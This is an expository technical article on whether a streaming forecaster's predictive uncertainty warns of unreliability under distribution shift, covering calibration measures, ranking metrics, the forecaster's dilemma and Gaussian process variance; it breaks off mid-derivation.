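# Predictive uncertainty as a warning that a streaming forecaster is unreliable under distribution shift

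## Streaming forecasts, shifting data and what counts as a warning

A streaming forecaster is a model that predicts the next values of a data stream and uses the true values, as they arrive, to make its next predictions. Weather stations, power grids, hospital monitors and payment systems all produce such streams. Many forecasters also output a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. If this measure rises when conditions arise that the training data did not cover, or when observations become scarce, it can warn users that a forecast may be unreliable before anyone has seen it fail. Whether it rises depends on how the model computes it and on what has changed in the stream.

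Osborne, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Real-Time Information Processing of Environmental Sensor Network Data Using Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, studied how an operator can infer quantities such as air temperature and wind speed in real time from a network of weather sensors. Sensors in such networks fail, drop offline and report late, and every reading contains some measurement noise. A small network of this kind might have twelve temperature stations in one valley, each due to report every ten minutes, and a forecaster that predicts the temperature at every station one hour ahead. The forecaster is trained on data from April to September, but it will also have to make predictions in winter and when some stations have failed.

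### Predict, observe, update

For station 7 on an ordinary afternoon, the routine goes like this:

1. At 14:00 the forecaster takes the readings it holds and predicts the temperature at station 7 for 15:00.
2. At 15:00 the station measures the temperature. The reading reaches the forecaster at once, or some time later.
3. The operator compares the reading with the 14:00 forecast and records the error.
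4. The forecaster takes the new reading into account (this is the update) and issues its next forecast.

Statisticians call this approach prequential, short for "predictive sequential". *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial abstract from the NIPS machine-learning conference, explains that no observation ever contributes to its own forecast, so the recorded errors do not make the method look better than it is. A plain running average of those errors gives each one equal weight, however old it is. In the valley, an average over the whole summer would hardly change in the first bad week of winter. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) therefore recommends a sliding window or a fading factor, either of which reduces the influence of old predictions.

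The word "update" can mean two different things. In some systems the model itself changes, as in *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018), which describes adjusting the model after each observed error, before the next item. In others the new reading only joins the data used for the next forecast. Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes*. They use a neural process, a neural network trained over many tasks to predict outcomes at new inputs from a set of observed input-outcome pairs (the context set). The network predicts a point, receives the true value and adds it to the context set before the next prediction. Osborne and colleagues do some of both, conditioning on the new readings and also reweighting several candidate models according to how well each fits the data so far.

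The four steps overlap in practice. Forecasts go out every ten minutes and reach an hour ahead, so six forecasts for station 7 are always pending. If the station's radio link delays readings by two hours, eighteen are pending. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) treats the pending predictions as a queue. An entry leaves the queue when its outcome arrives, and the original prediction is scored, even if other outcomes have improved the model since. Later revisions can be scored as well, but a fruit grower who acts on a frost forecast when it appears has no use for them.

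Some outcomes never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes delays and gaps that are related to the outcomes or the model's decisions, which bias the error record, from those that are not, which only leave it out of date. Batteries that die in hard frost bias the record because they remove the coldest outcomes, which may well be the ones the forecaster got most wrong.

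### What the forecaster states

A forecaster with uncertainty outputs a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of an outcome it has not yet seen. The distribution is often summarized by the predictive mean, μ, and the predictive standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the outcome typically falls from μ. Suppose the 14:00 forecast for station 7 has μ = 18 °C and σ = 1 °C. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the 90% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with 90% probability, runs from about 16.4 to 19.6 °C. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so over many forecasts about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside its 90% intervals. It is overconfident if its intervals contain the outcome less often than stated. The concern in the valley is that σ stays at 1 °C in December while the errors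 grow to 4 °C.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard account. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so even the best model of a coin flip can give only probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can in principle remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50% but unsure of a 20% estimate based on little data. At station 7, gusts and passing clouds cause aleatoric uncertainty. If the station has sent no readings since morning, the forecaster's uncertainty about its current temperature is epistemic.

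The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not sharp. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that what counts as irreducible depends on what one measures. For example, a camera that shows approaching clouds lets the forecaster predict some of the afternoon variation that had seemed random. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers give the two terms more meanings than two terms can express.

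Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges the definition more directly, with an example in which all the training data come from one region and a hidden factor affects outcomes only in another. No amount of further data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, yet a single noise-free observation from the second removes it. Similarly, a million temperature readings from the valley floor may leave the temperature on the ridge as uncertain as before, if the factor that determines the ridge temperature doesn't affect the valley readings. A claim that more data would help therefore needs to specify where the data would come from.

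A single σ often combines both kinds of uncertainty, so a wide interval alone is weak evidence that the forecaster has become unreliable. On a gusty afternoon, for example, σ may be 2 °C even though every station and the forecaster are working properly. The outcome is hard to predict, so a wide interval is appropriate.

### Sparse observations, covariate shift and concept shift

Three different troubles can befall the network, and they do not leave the same traces.

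A storm knocks out stations 5, 6 and 7 on the north slope. Weather patterns there are unchanged, but the observations are now sparse, and any estimate for the slope must rely on stations several kilometres away. An operator can detect the missing data by counting readings. It is harder to judge how much the loss matters, since losing one of three sensors that stand side by side removes very little information.

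In December the air temperature falls to −12 °C, which never occurred in the April-to-September training data. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The same physics still governs how conditions in the valley change from hour to hour, but the forecaster has to apply what it learned to inputs far from those it was trained on. It may still forecast well, but nothing in its training data guarantees that.

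Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. One July a farmer floods the meadow around station 7. With the same sun, wind and readings elsewhere, afternoons there now warm by two degrees less. The inputs to the first forecast after the flooding look ordinary, so a signal that depends only on the inputs has nothing to react to. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that one can observe a change in the inputs without outcomes, whereas a change in the relation shows only once outcomes arrive. This distinction is less sharp in a stream, because outcomes become inputs to later forecasts. By evening, the next forecasts already use the cooler readings from station 7.

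A change of season can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on the forecaster's inputs. If they include the height of the sun, winter may be largely covariate shift. Without that input, a reading of 5 °C at 14:00 precedes a mild hour in April but a quick drop toward dusk in December. The same input then leads to different outcomes, so the season is a concept shift for that forecaster. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes that the two kinds of shift often occur together. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) illustrates both in regression on an industrial stream and finds that they cannot be distinguished from the outcome series alone.

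Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), people who work on data streams commonly call every such change "concept drift". Others distinguish virtual drift (in the inputs) from real drift (in the relation between inputs and target). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in the inputs and proposes "pure covariate drift" for a change in the inputs alone, which is what "covariate shift" means above. "Distribution shift" covers any difference between the training data and the data the model now receives.

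How a shift unfolds over time matters as well as its type. The flooded meadow is an abrupt change. Winter arrives gradually and returns each year, so a forecaster that keeps the readings from its first winter will have some relevant data for the second.

### Two kinds of signal

An advance warning is a rise in stated uncertainty before the forecast's outcome arrives. An error-based alarm is a signal the operator computes from forecast errors after outcomes arrive.

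At station 7, a jump in σ from 1 °C to 3 °C in the 14:00 forecast is visible at 14:00, but the error of that forecast is not available until 15:00, or 17:00 with the slow radio link. One large error may be due to chance, so a sensible alarm based on errors waits for several. Solozobov calls the gap between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". It lasts days to months in the fraud, credit and clinical systems he writes about, and a forecaster's is never shorter than its horizon. A change that starts small adds further delay. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) warns that error rates may stay flat in the early stages of a change.

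*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes two kinds of drift detector. Most conventional detectors track error rates, so they need true outcomes, which are scarce and costly. Others use the model's own uncertainty in place of its errors.

Predictive uncertainty, used as a stand-in for error, comes from the same model whose reliability is in question. Solozobov describes this circularity in a related technique that estimates a classifier's accuracy from its own probabilities. The estimate holds only while those probabilities are well calibrated, and concept shift undermines that calibration. An error-based alarm arrives late, but it uses observed outcomes.

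Updating makes this boundary somewhat less clear. Suppose the forecaster misses badly on the first two afternoons after the flooding, and the update then widens σ for the third. The wider σ is an advance warning for the third forecast because it precedes the outcome, but it comes too late for the first two, whose errors caused it. So when a forecaster's σ rises after a change, it matters whether it rose with the first affected forecast or only after some bad ones.

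### What an advance warning must do

The basic requirement is that stated uncertainty rise when errors rise. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applies this to classifiers. As the data shift further and accuracy falls, uncertainty should ideally rise with the loss. In a classifier, spread-out class probabilities correspond to a large σ.

σ should also stay low when the forecaster is reliable. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, stress that some shifts degrade a model and others do not, and a good monitor should not raise an alarm for the harmless ones. In a week of still, overcast December weather, for example, the inputs might lie outside the training data, but the temperature barely moves and almost any forecast is right. A large σ all week might be defensible given the information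 the forecaster had, but it would teach the operator to ignore the next large σ. A more sensitive signal will tend to produce more false alarms, so setting a threshold on σ means trading them against missed failures.

The warning must also come early enough to act on, and how early depends on the action. The fruit grower may need an hour to light the orchard heaters, while a technician may need two days to reach the north slope.

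### What a user can do with one

The simplest response is to abstain, issuing no forecast for station 7 until conditions improve. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys models that abstain when a mistake is likely. Abstention is less developed for forecasts of a quantity like temperature than for classification, according to *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023). Abstaining well is hard in both settings because it requires estimating how wrong a prediction is likely to be, which is usually much harder than making the prediction.

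If someone still needs a number, the operator can fall back on a simpler forecast, such as the station's last reading or the average for that hour and date in past years. The fallback has to work despite the current problem. The last reading is useless if station 7 has failed. After the flooding, the last reading reflects the new conditions within the hour, while the historical average still describes the meadow when it was dry.

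The operator can also collect more data. Osborne and colleagues built a system that chooses when to take a reading, and from which sensor, to keep uncertainty below a set threshold with as few readings as possible. Young's objection applies here, since for the ridge, one portable sensor there may be more useful than doubling the reporting rate on the valley floor. Sometimes the right response is to replace a faulty sensor, an option that *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) mentions. After a concept shift, new readings help only if the forecaster also stops relying on the old ones.

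Each response takes resources, and a signal alone is not enough to choose between them. As *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "Alarms are not actions". It proposes using easily obtained signals, including stated uncertainty, to decide when to collect a few true outcomes. Those outcomes then determine whether the system carries on with minor corrections or stops predicting and moves to stronger measures such as retraining. In the valley, the first response to a jump in σ on the north slope would be to measure the temperature there.

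## How calibration is measured and what it leaves out

After a year of forecasts every ten minutes, the operator of the valley network has more than fifty thousand records for station 7, each pairing a predictive distribution with the temperature that followed. The operator can use them to check whether the stated σ was well calibrated, but the answer depends on the measure. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that the measures often disagreed about the same forecasts. A researcher could therefore pick whichever measure makes a method look successful.

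### Coverage and quantile calibration

The simplest check is to count. If forecast i has a prediction interval from Lᵢ to Uᵢ and the outcome is yᵢ, then over N forecasts

coverage = (1/N) Σ 1{Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the 90% intervals at station 7 have a coverage of 78%, the forecaster is overconfident. If they have a coverage of 98%, they are wider than they need to be.

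Widening every interval raises coverage, so coverage means little unless the width is reported with it. The coverage width-based criterion, one of the measures that Wibbeke and colleagues tested, combines the two by taking the average width and adding a penalty when coverage falls below its target. Coverage also doesn't show whether the misses fall above or below the intervals. The 90% intervals at station 7 can have exactly 90% coverage even if every miss is on the cold side, where misses can harm the fruit grower's crop.

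Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use a stricter definition that covers all levels at once. Let F(y) be the probability that a forecast gives to values up to y. The forecast's p-quantile is then the value at which F reaches p. A forecaster is calibrated in their sense if, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of outcomes at or below the p-quantile approaches p as the forecasts accumulate. To measure the departure from this, they choose levels p₁ to pₘ, find the observed share p̂ⱼ for each, and compute

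calibration error = Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

with all the weights wⱼ equal to 1 in their experiments. Suppose the operator checks the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles at station 7 and finds 18%, 50% and 82% of outcomes below them. The calibration error is 0.08² + 0 + 0.08² = 0.0128, and the intervals are too narrow. But observed shares of 2%, 50% and 98% give 0.0128 as well, and then the intervals are too wide. It is better to plot the observed shares against the stated ones, which Kuleshov and colleagues also recommend.

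They then use the observed shares to correct the forecaster. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the stated 95% quantile, their method relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. For one neural network, on a small dataset about cars, this cut the calibration error from 0.205 to 0.017. The method is guaranteed to achieve calibration given enough data, but only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. If the operator fits the correction on data from April to September, it may not hold in winter.

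### The probability integral transform and standardized residuals

The probability integral transform, or PIT, of an outcome y is F(y), the probability that the forecast assigned to values no higher than y. For a normal forecast with μ = 18 °C and σ = 1 °C, an outcome of 19.3 °C has a PIT of about 0.90. If every forecast matches the true distribution of its outcome, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

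Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read departures from flatness. A U shape often means the predictive distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in their tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope from one side to the other means they are biased. The histogram also shows the coverage of every central interval. With 20 bins, for instance, the middle 18 hold the outcomes that fell inside their 90% intervals.

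A standardized residual is the prediction error divided by the predicted standard deviation:

z = (y − μ) / σ.

If μ and σ are right, the z values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mean of 0.5 indicates that outcomes exceed the forecasts by half the stated uncertainty on average, and a standard deviation of 2 indicates that errors are typically twice as large as stated. Unlike coverage, these statistics reflect the size of each miss. With σ = 1 °C, errors of 1.7 °C and 4 °C both count simply as outside the interval, but their z values are 1.7 and 4. However, a few extreme readings from a failing sensor can dominate the standard deviation. The z values can also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the predictive distribution has the wrong shape.

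### Why calibration on average does not imply a warning

All of these measures are averages over a stretch of the stream, so they can hide poor calibration in part of it. For example, a forecaster might issue 1,000 forecasts with 90% intervals, 900 in stable conditions and 100 after a shift. If the intervals contain 855 of the first 900 outcomes (95%) but only 45 of the last 100 (45%), overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

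A forecaster could produce these numbers without reacting to the shift at all. For example, suppose its σ stays at 1 °C and its errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.84 °C in the calm part and 2.75 °C in the shifted part. This would give the same coverages. The intervals would be slightly too wide for most of the year and far too narrow during the shift, and these faults would cancel out in the coverage for the whole year.

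They cancel exactly only at the 90% level. The same forecaster's 50% intervals contain 54% of outcomes, its 99% intervals contain 96%, and its standardized residuals have a standard deviation of 1.18. An operator who looks at several levels therefore has a weak hint that something is wrong, but cannot tell from it which hundred forecasts are responsible.

A forecaster can be calibrated at every level and never warn that it is unreliable. Kuleshov and colleagues mention a forecaster that ignores its inputs and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. At station 7, it would issue the distribution of all recorded temperatures, the same on a July afternoon as on a January night. As long as the climate doesn't change, outcomes fall below each quantile as often as they should.

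Gneiting and colleagues compared this forecaster with three others in a simulation, and all four produced PIT histograms that look flat. Each of the 10,000 steps draws a number μ, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, and then an outcome from a distribution centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and states exactly that distribution. The climatological forecaster always states the long-run distribution. The unfocused forecaster mixes the right distribution with one displaced by 1 in a random direction. Hamill's forecaster, which takes its name from an earlier example by Hamill, picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one too high by 0.5, one too low by 0.5, and one correctly centred but too wide.

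| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The four have nearly the same coverage but differ in interval width. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. It can be measured by the average interval width or, as Kuleshov and colleagues do, by the average variance. Calibration has to come first because a forecaster that states σ = 0.01 °C every time is extremely sharp, however large its errors are.

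Sharpness also doesn't show whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty warns of larger errors. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster's intervals correctly stay the same width because the noise never changes. Hamill's forecaster varies its width, but its wide forecasts are the correctly centred ones, so its errors are on average smallest when its stated uncertainty is largest. An operator who trusted its σ as a warning would be worse off than one who ignored it, and neither the coverage nor the histogram shows this.

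### Scores that combine calibration and sharpness

The last two columns of the table are scoring rules, which give each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The log score is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y),

where f is the density of the predictive distribution, so the penalty is large if the forecast gave little probability to what happened. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

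CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the gap between the predictive distribution and a distribution that puts all its probability on the actual outcome. It is in the same units as the outcome, here degrees, and equals the absolute error when the forecast has no uncertainty. Both rules are proper, which means the expected penalty is lowest when the stated distribution is the true one.

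At station 7, the forecast has μ = 18 °C and the outcome is 22 °C. With σ = 1 °C, the log score is 8.9 and the CRPS is 3.4 °C. If σ had risen to 3 °C beforehand, the log score would have been 2.9 and the CRPS 2.6 °C. But if the outcome is 18 °C, the wider forecast does worse. Its log score is 2.0 instead of 0.9, and its CRPS is 0.70 °C instead of 0.23 °C. Raising σ as a warning therefore improves the average score when the warning is justified and worsens it when the warning is false.

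How much a forecaster's score improves when it states the right σ depends heavily on the scoring rule. On the stream with coverages of 95% and 45%, the forecaster with σ fixed at 1 °C has an average log score of 1.61. One that makes the same point predictions but states the right σ in each part gets 1.36. Their average CRPS values are 0.61 °C and 0.58 °C, a difference of about 4% that would be easy to overlook. The log score reacts more strongly to large errors that come with a small σ. For the same reason it is not robust, as Gneiting and colleagues point out, and a single absurd reading can ruin a month's average.

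Unlike coverage, neither score has a target value. A log score of 1.61 might be excellent for a site in a gusty valley but poor for one on a calm plain. If the average score gets worse in December, the forecaster may have become overconfident, or December weather may be harder to predict. These scores are much better for comparing forecasters on the same outcomes than for judging whether one forecaster's warnings work.

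### Whether uncertainty ranks the errors

A user who wants a warning cares whether large σ goes with large errors. Spearman's rank correlation tests this by ranking the forecasts by σ and by the size of the error, then measuring how well the two rankings agree. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), which applies the measure to models of atoms, notes that rescaling σ doesn't change it as long as the order is preserved. The correlation therefore tests whether the uncertainty is informative, but not whether its size is right.

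Sparsification curves present the same idea as a picture. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) uses them for networks that estimate motion between video frames. One removes the most uncertain predictions step by step and plots the error of those that remain, which should fall. The best possible curve, called the oracle, comes from removing predictions in order of their actual errors. *ImmuVis* (2026), a paper on tissue imaging, gives the formula for the area between the two curves:

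AUSE = ∫₀¹ [err_σ(f) − err_oracle(f)] df,

where err_σ(f) is the root mean squared error after removing the fraction f with the largest σ, and err_oracle(f) is the same after removing the largest errors. AUSE is zero only if σ puts the predictions in exactly the same order as their errors.

Even a forecaster with the correct σ can't achieve a perfect correlation between σ and the size of its errors, because part of every error is chance. On the 95/45 stream, a forecaster with the correct σ in both parts has an ordinary correlation of only about 0.54. Where the noise is constant, the correct σ is constant too, so it can't rank the errors by size. A modest correlation therefore doesn't prove that an uncertainty estimate is bad.

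Uncertainty estimates can rank errors perfectly and still give useless intervals. Suppose σ is always one tenth of the error that follows. AUSE is then zero and the rank correlation is 1. But a 90% interval extends only 1.64σ to either side of the prediction, about a sixth of the error, so no outcome falls inside it.

In practice, predicted uncertainty can rank errors well but understate their size. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten copies of a neural network to predict daily streamflow in 269 river catchments in Western Canada. They trained on data from 1980 to 2005, tested on 2013 to 2022, and used the spread among the ten predictions as the uncertainty. The spread ranked the errors almost as well as the oracle, with an AUSE of 0.071. But the errors were about twice as large as the spread at ordinary flows and about four times as large at the highest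 predicted flows. Because the errors grew faster than the spread, multiplying the spread by a single factor could not correct it at both flow levels.

Some of this gap is expected, because the spread measures only disagreement among the ten networks. It leaves out measurement noise and mistakes that all ten share, which push the ratio above 1. The growth of the ratio with flow is more informative. The good ranking also calls for some caution. Gallant and Wilson got nearly as good a result by ranking the days by predicted flow alone, with no uncertainty estimate, because big rivers in flood are hard to predict.

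To test size as well as order, one can sort the forecasts by σ, divide them into B bins, and compare error with stated uncertainty in each. The expected normalized calibration error does this:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV(b) − RMSE(b)| / RMV(b),

where RMSE(b) is the root mean squared error in bin b and RMV(b) is the square root of the average predicted variance there. Wibbeke and colleagues rate ENCE, along with the coverage width-based criterion, as the most dependable measure in their tests. It has a serious gap for present purposes. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, point out that ENCE is zero if σ is the same for every forecast and matches the overall error. On the 95/45 stream, a constant σ of 1.18 °C would do it.

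Lakara and colleagues adopt the remedy of also reporting how much σ varies, measured as its standard deviation divided by its mean. More variation does not by itself make the uncertainty estimates better. In their test on temperature data, a single model's σ varied more than a ten-model ensemble's (0.55 against 0.39), but its ENCE was more than three times as high.

### Selective prediction

Ranking is enough for a user who only wants to know when to disregard a forecast. In selective prediction, the forecaster issues a forecast only if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold τ. With σ as the uncertainty, two numbers describe the result. One is the coverage of the forecasts that it does issue. The other is

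prediction rate = (1/N) Σ 1{σᵢ ≤ τ},

the share of occasions on which it issues one. The hope is that abstaining will bring coverage back toward 90%. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, put this to the test on image data where many methods had become highly overconfident.

Suppose σ rises after the shift on the 95/45 stream, even if by far too little. The operator can then set τ just below the higher values and withhold all hundred bad forecasts, which gives a prediction rate of 90% and 95% coverage on the remaining forecasts. If σ stays constant, every threshold lets through either all of the forecasts or none. If σ varies at random, withholding a tenth of the forecasts leaves coverage at 90%, so the operator loses a hundred forecasts without improving coverage.

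Both coverage and the prediction rate are necessary, because a threshold that accepts only windless nights might give very good coverage at a prediction rate of 5%. Choosing τ is also harder than the example suggests, since the operator has to do it before the shift, from data that may not include the high values of σ.

### Groups, and the forecaster's dilemma

An average over all forecasts can hide poor calibration in a tenth of them. The obvious fix is to compute the average separately for groups of forecasts, but this requires deciding how to form the groups.

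Grouping by the forecast itself is safe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) calls a forecaster auto-calibrated if, among all the occasions on which it issues the same distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. In the valley, forecasts with σ = 1 °C should have errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and those with σ = 3 °C a standard deviation of 3 °C. If this holds, a user can trust that when σ jumps, the spread of the errors rises to match.

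Even so, auto-calibration does not guarantee that σ will jump. The climatological forecaster passes because it always issues the same distribution and the outcomes follow it. To catch a forecaster that gives no warning when it is unreliable, the operator has to group forecasts by something outside the forecast, such as the month, the station, or the number of neighbouring sensors that were working. Winter forecasts with a coverage of 45% would then be easy to spot. However, grouping leaves fewer forecasts in each sample. With 100 independent forecasts in a group, the measured coverage of well-calibrated 90% intervals will typically be off by 3 percentage points through chance, and with 20 forecasts by nearly 7.

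Grouping forecasts by outcome can make a worse forecaster look better. A fruit grower who has lost blossom to frost, for example, will want to know how the forecaster did on the coldest nights. Lerch and colleagues show the problem with a simulation in which outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, of which one third is predictable and two thirds is noise. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error is 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, it is 1.35 for the perfect forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist. The ranking also reverses under the CRPS and the log score.

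An extreme outcome usually combines a moderately high expectation with a lot of luck, which nobody can forecast. In this simulation, the perfect forecasts that preceded an outcome of 2 average only 0.67, so the forecaster looks biased by 1.33, although no one with the same information could have done better. The perfect 90% interval extends 1.34 to each side of the forecast, and its coverage among outcomes of 2 works out to about 51%. That is nearly as bad as the 45% coverage on the shifted tenth of the stream, even though there is no shift here.

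Evaluating forecasts only after extreme outcomes creates what Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma, because anyone who expects to be questioned only after disasters does best by always predicting disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday, where managers ask whether the forecast predicted it. It argues that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, even if it looks harmless. The bias shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable, and Lerch and colleagues find that when noise is low enough, the perfect forecaster scores best on extreme outcomes too.

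For users who care mostly about extremes, Lerch and colleagues recommend a score that puts its weight on a range of values instead of a selection of cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the weight w(x) might be 1 for frost temperatures and 0 otherwise. Every forecast counts, including the false alarms. In their simulation this restores the right order, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. The climatological forecaster gets 0.019, however, so the score is much better at exposing exaggeration than at exposing silence.

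In their streamflow study, Gallant and Wilson grouped days by observed flow and also by predicted flow. In the top tenth by observed flow, the errors were 5.8 times as large as the spread and the predictions were too low by 1.3 mm a day. In the top tenth by predicted flow, the errors were 4.3 times as large as the spread and the predictions were too low by only 0.25 mm a day. Most of the apparent bias therefore came from the grouping, while most of the overconfidence was real. For flows above any in the training record, they report errors 18 times as large as the spread. That figure comes from grouping by observed flow and rests on 603 days' worth of catchment data, so it is probably best to treat it as an upper estimate.

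An operator who identifies the "shifted" part of a stream by its large errors makes the same mistake. If an ideal forecaster's record is split into batches of 20 independent forecasts, the worst tenth of the batches will have a coverage of about 77% by chance alone. The operator should use the calendar, the inputs or the maintenance log to choose groups for testing a warning, and should do so before looking at the errors.

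### Forecasts several steps ahead

Many forecasters predict several horizons at once, such as the temperature one to six hours ahead. A single coverage figure for all horizons can hide errors, just as a single figure for all seasons can. Suppose 96% of outcomes fall below the stated 90% quantile one hour ahead, and 84% do six hours ahead. With equal numbers of forecasts at these two horizons, the pooled share is 90%.

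*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two ways of counting. The pooled calibration error averages the observed shares over all horizons, then compares the averages with the stated levels. The horizon-wise error makes the comparison at each horizon, then averages the absolute differences. The horizon-wise error is never smaller than the pooled error, and it was larger in 98% of cases for the paper's pretrained forecasters. In the example, the pooled error is 0 and the horizon-wise error is 6 percentage points.

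This limits what recalibration can do. A method that relabels quantiles the same way at every horizon can remove the pooled error, but the paper proves that the horizon-wise error stays at least half the original difference between the two errors, or 3 points here. Lowering the 96% also lowers the 84%. An operator has to fit a separate correction for each horizon, with less data for each.

Pooling forecasts across horizons can also make σ seem to warn of unreliable forecasts when it does not. Suppose σ is always 1 °C for the next hour and always 3 °C for six hours ahead, and both values are correct on average. Across the pooled forecasts, σ and the size of the error have a correlation of about 0.5, but only because the distant future is harder to predict. Within each horizon σ is constant, and it would stay constant even as the meadow flooded. Ranking measures therefore need to compare forecasts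 at the same horizon and in conditions not already known to differ in difficulty, as night and a gusty afternoon do. The longest horizons also dominate a pooled average CRPS, because errors usually grow with the horizon.

Finally, forecasts that overlap in time do not fail independently. Gneiting and colleagues note that even for an ideal forecaster, the PIT values of forecasts k steps ahead can depend on one another across up to k − 1 steps. At station 7, with a forecast every ten minutes for an hour ahead, k is 6. A sudden gust of cold air can put six outcomes in a row outside their intervals, so a run of six misses may provide little more evidence than a single miss.

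## What a Gaussian process's variance can and cannot register

A forecaster's σ can rise with its errors only if the calculation of σ depends on whatever caused them. That calculation is hard to follow in most neural networks, but in a Gaussian process it is a single formula that shows what σ depends on. Osborne and colleagues built their sensor-network system on Gaussian processes, and Mortimer and colleagues regard the method as the gold standard for coherent updating on a stream.

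### From a kernel to a forecast

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. *Regression*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, defines it by the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. At station 7, the function could be the temperature over time, measured as the difference from the usual value for that hour and date. The values at 14:00 and 15:00 are then two correlated normal variables, so a reading of the first changes the probabilities for the second.

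The strength of that connection comes from the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs x and x′. A very common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The prior variance s² is the variance of the function's value before any readings arrive. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before that value can change much. The function has nearly the same value at inputs much closer together than ℓ, and its values at inputs several length scales apart are almost unrelated.

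Suppose the forecaster holds n readings y, each with measurement noise of variance η². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, I the identity matrix, and k\* the list of kernel values between the observed inputs and a new input x\*. If the function's prior mean is zero, its value at x\* has a normal distribution with

mean = k\*ᵀ (K + η²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + η²I)⁻¹ k\*.

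The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is s² minus a term for the information the readings provide. To forecast the next reading instead of the underlying value, one adds η² to this variance. The square root of the sum is the forecaster's σ.

The readings y appear in the first formula but not in the second. As *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes, the variance depends only on the observed inputs, the kernel and the noise variance. If the kernel settings are fixed, changing the readings does not change the variance.

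### One reading at three distances

The simplest case has one reading, with ℓ = 1, s² = 1 and η² = 0.01. K is then just the number 1, and at distance d from the reading the formula becomes

variance = 1 − exp(−d²) / 1.01.

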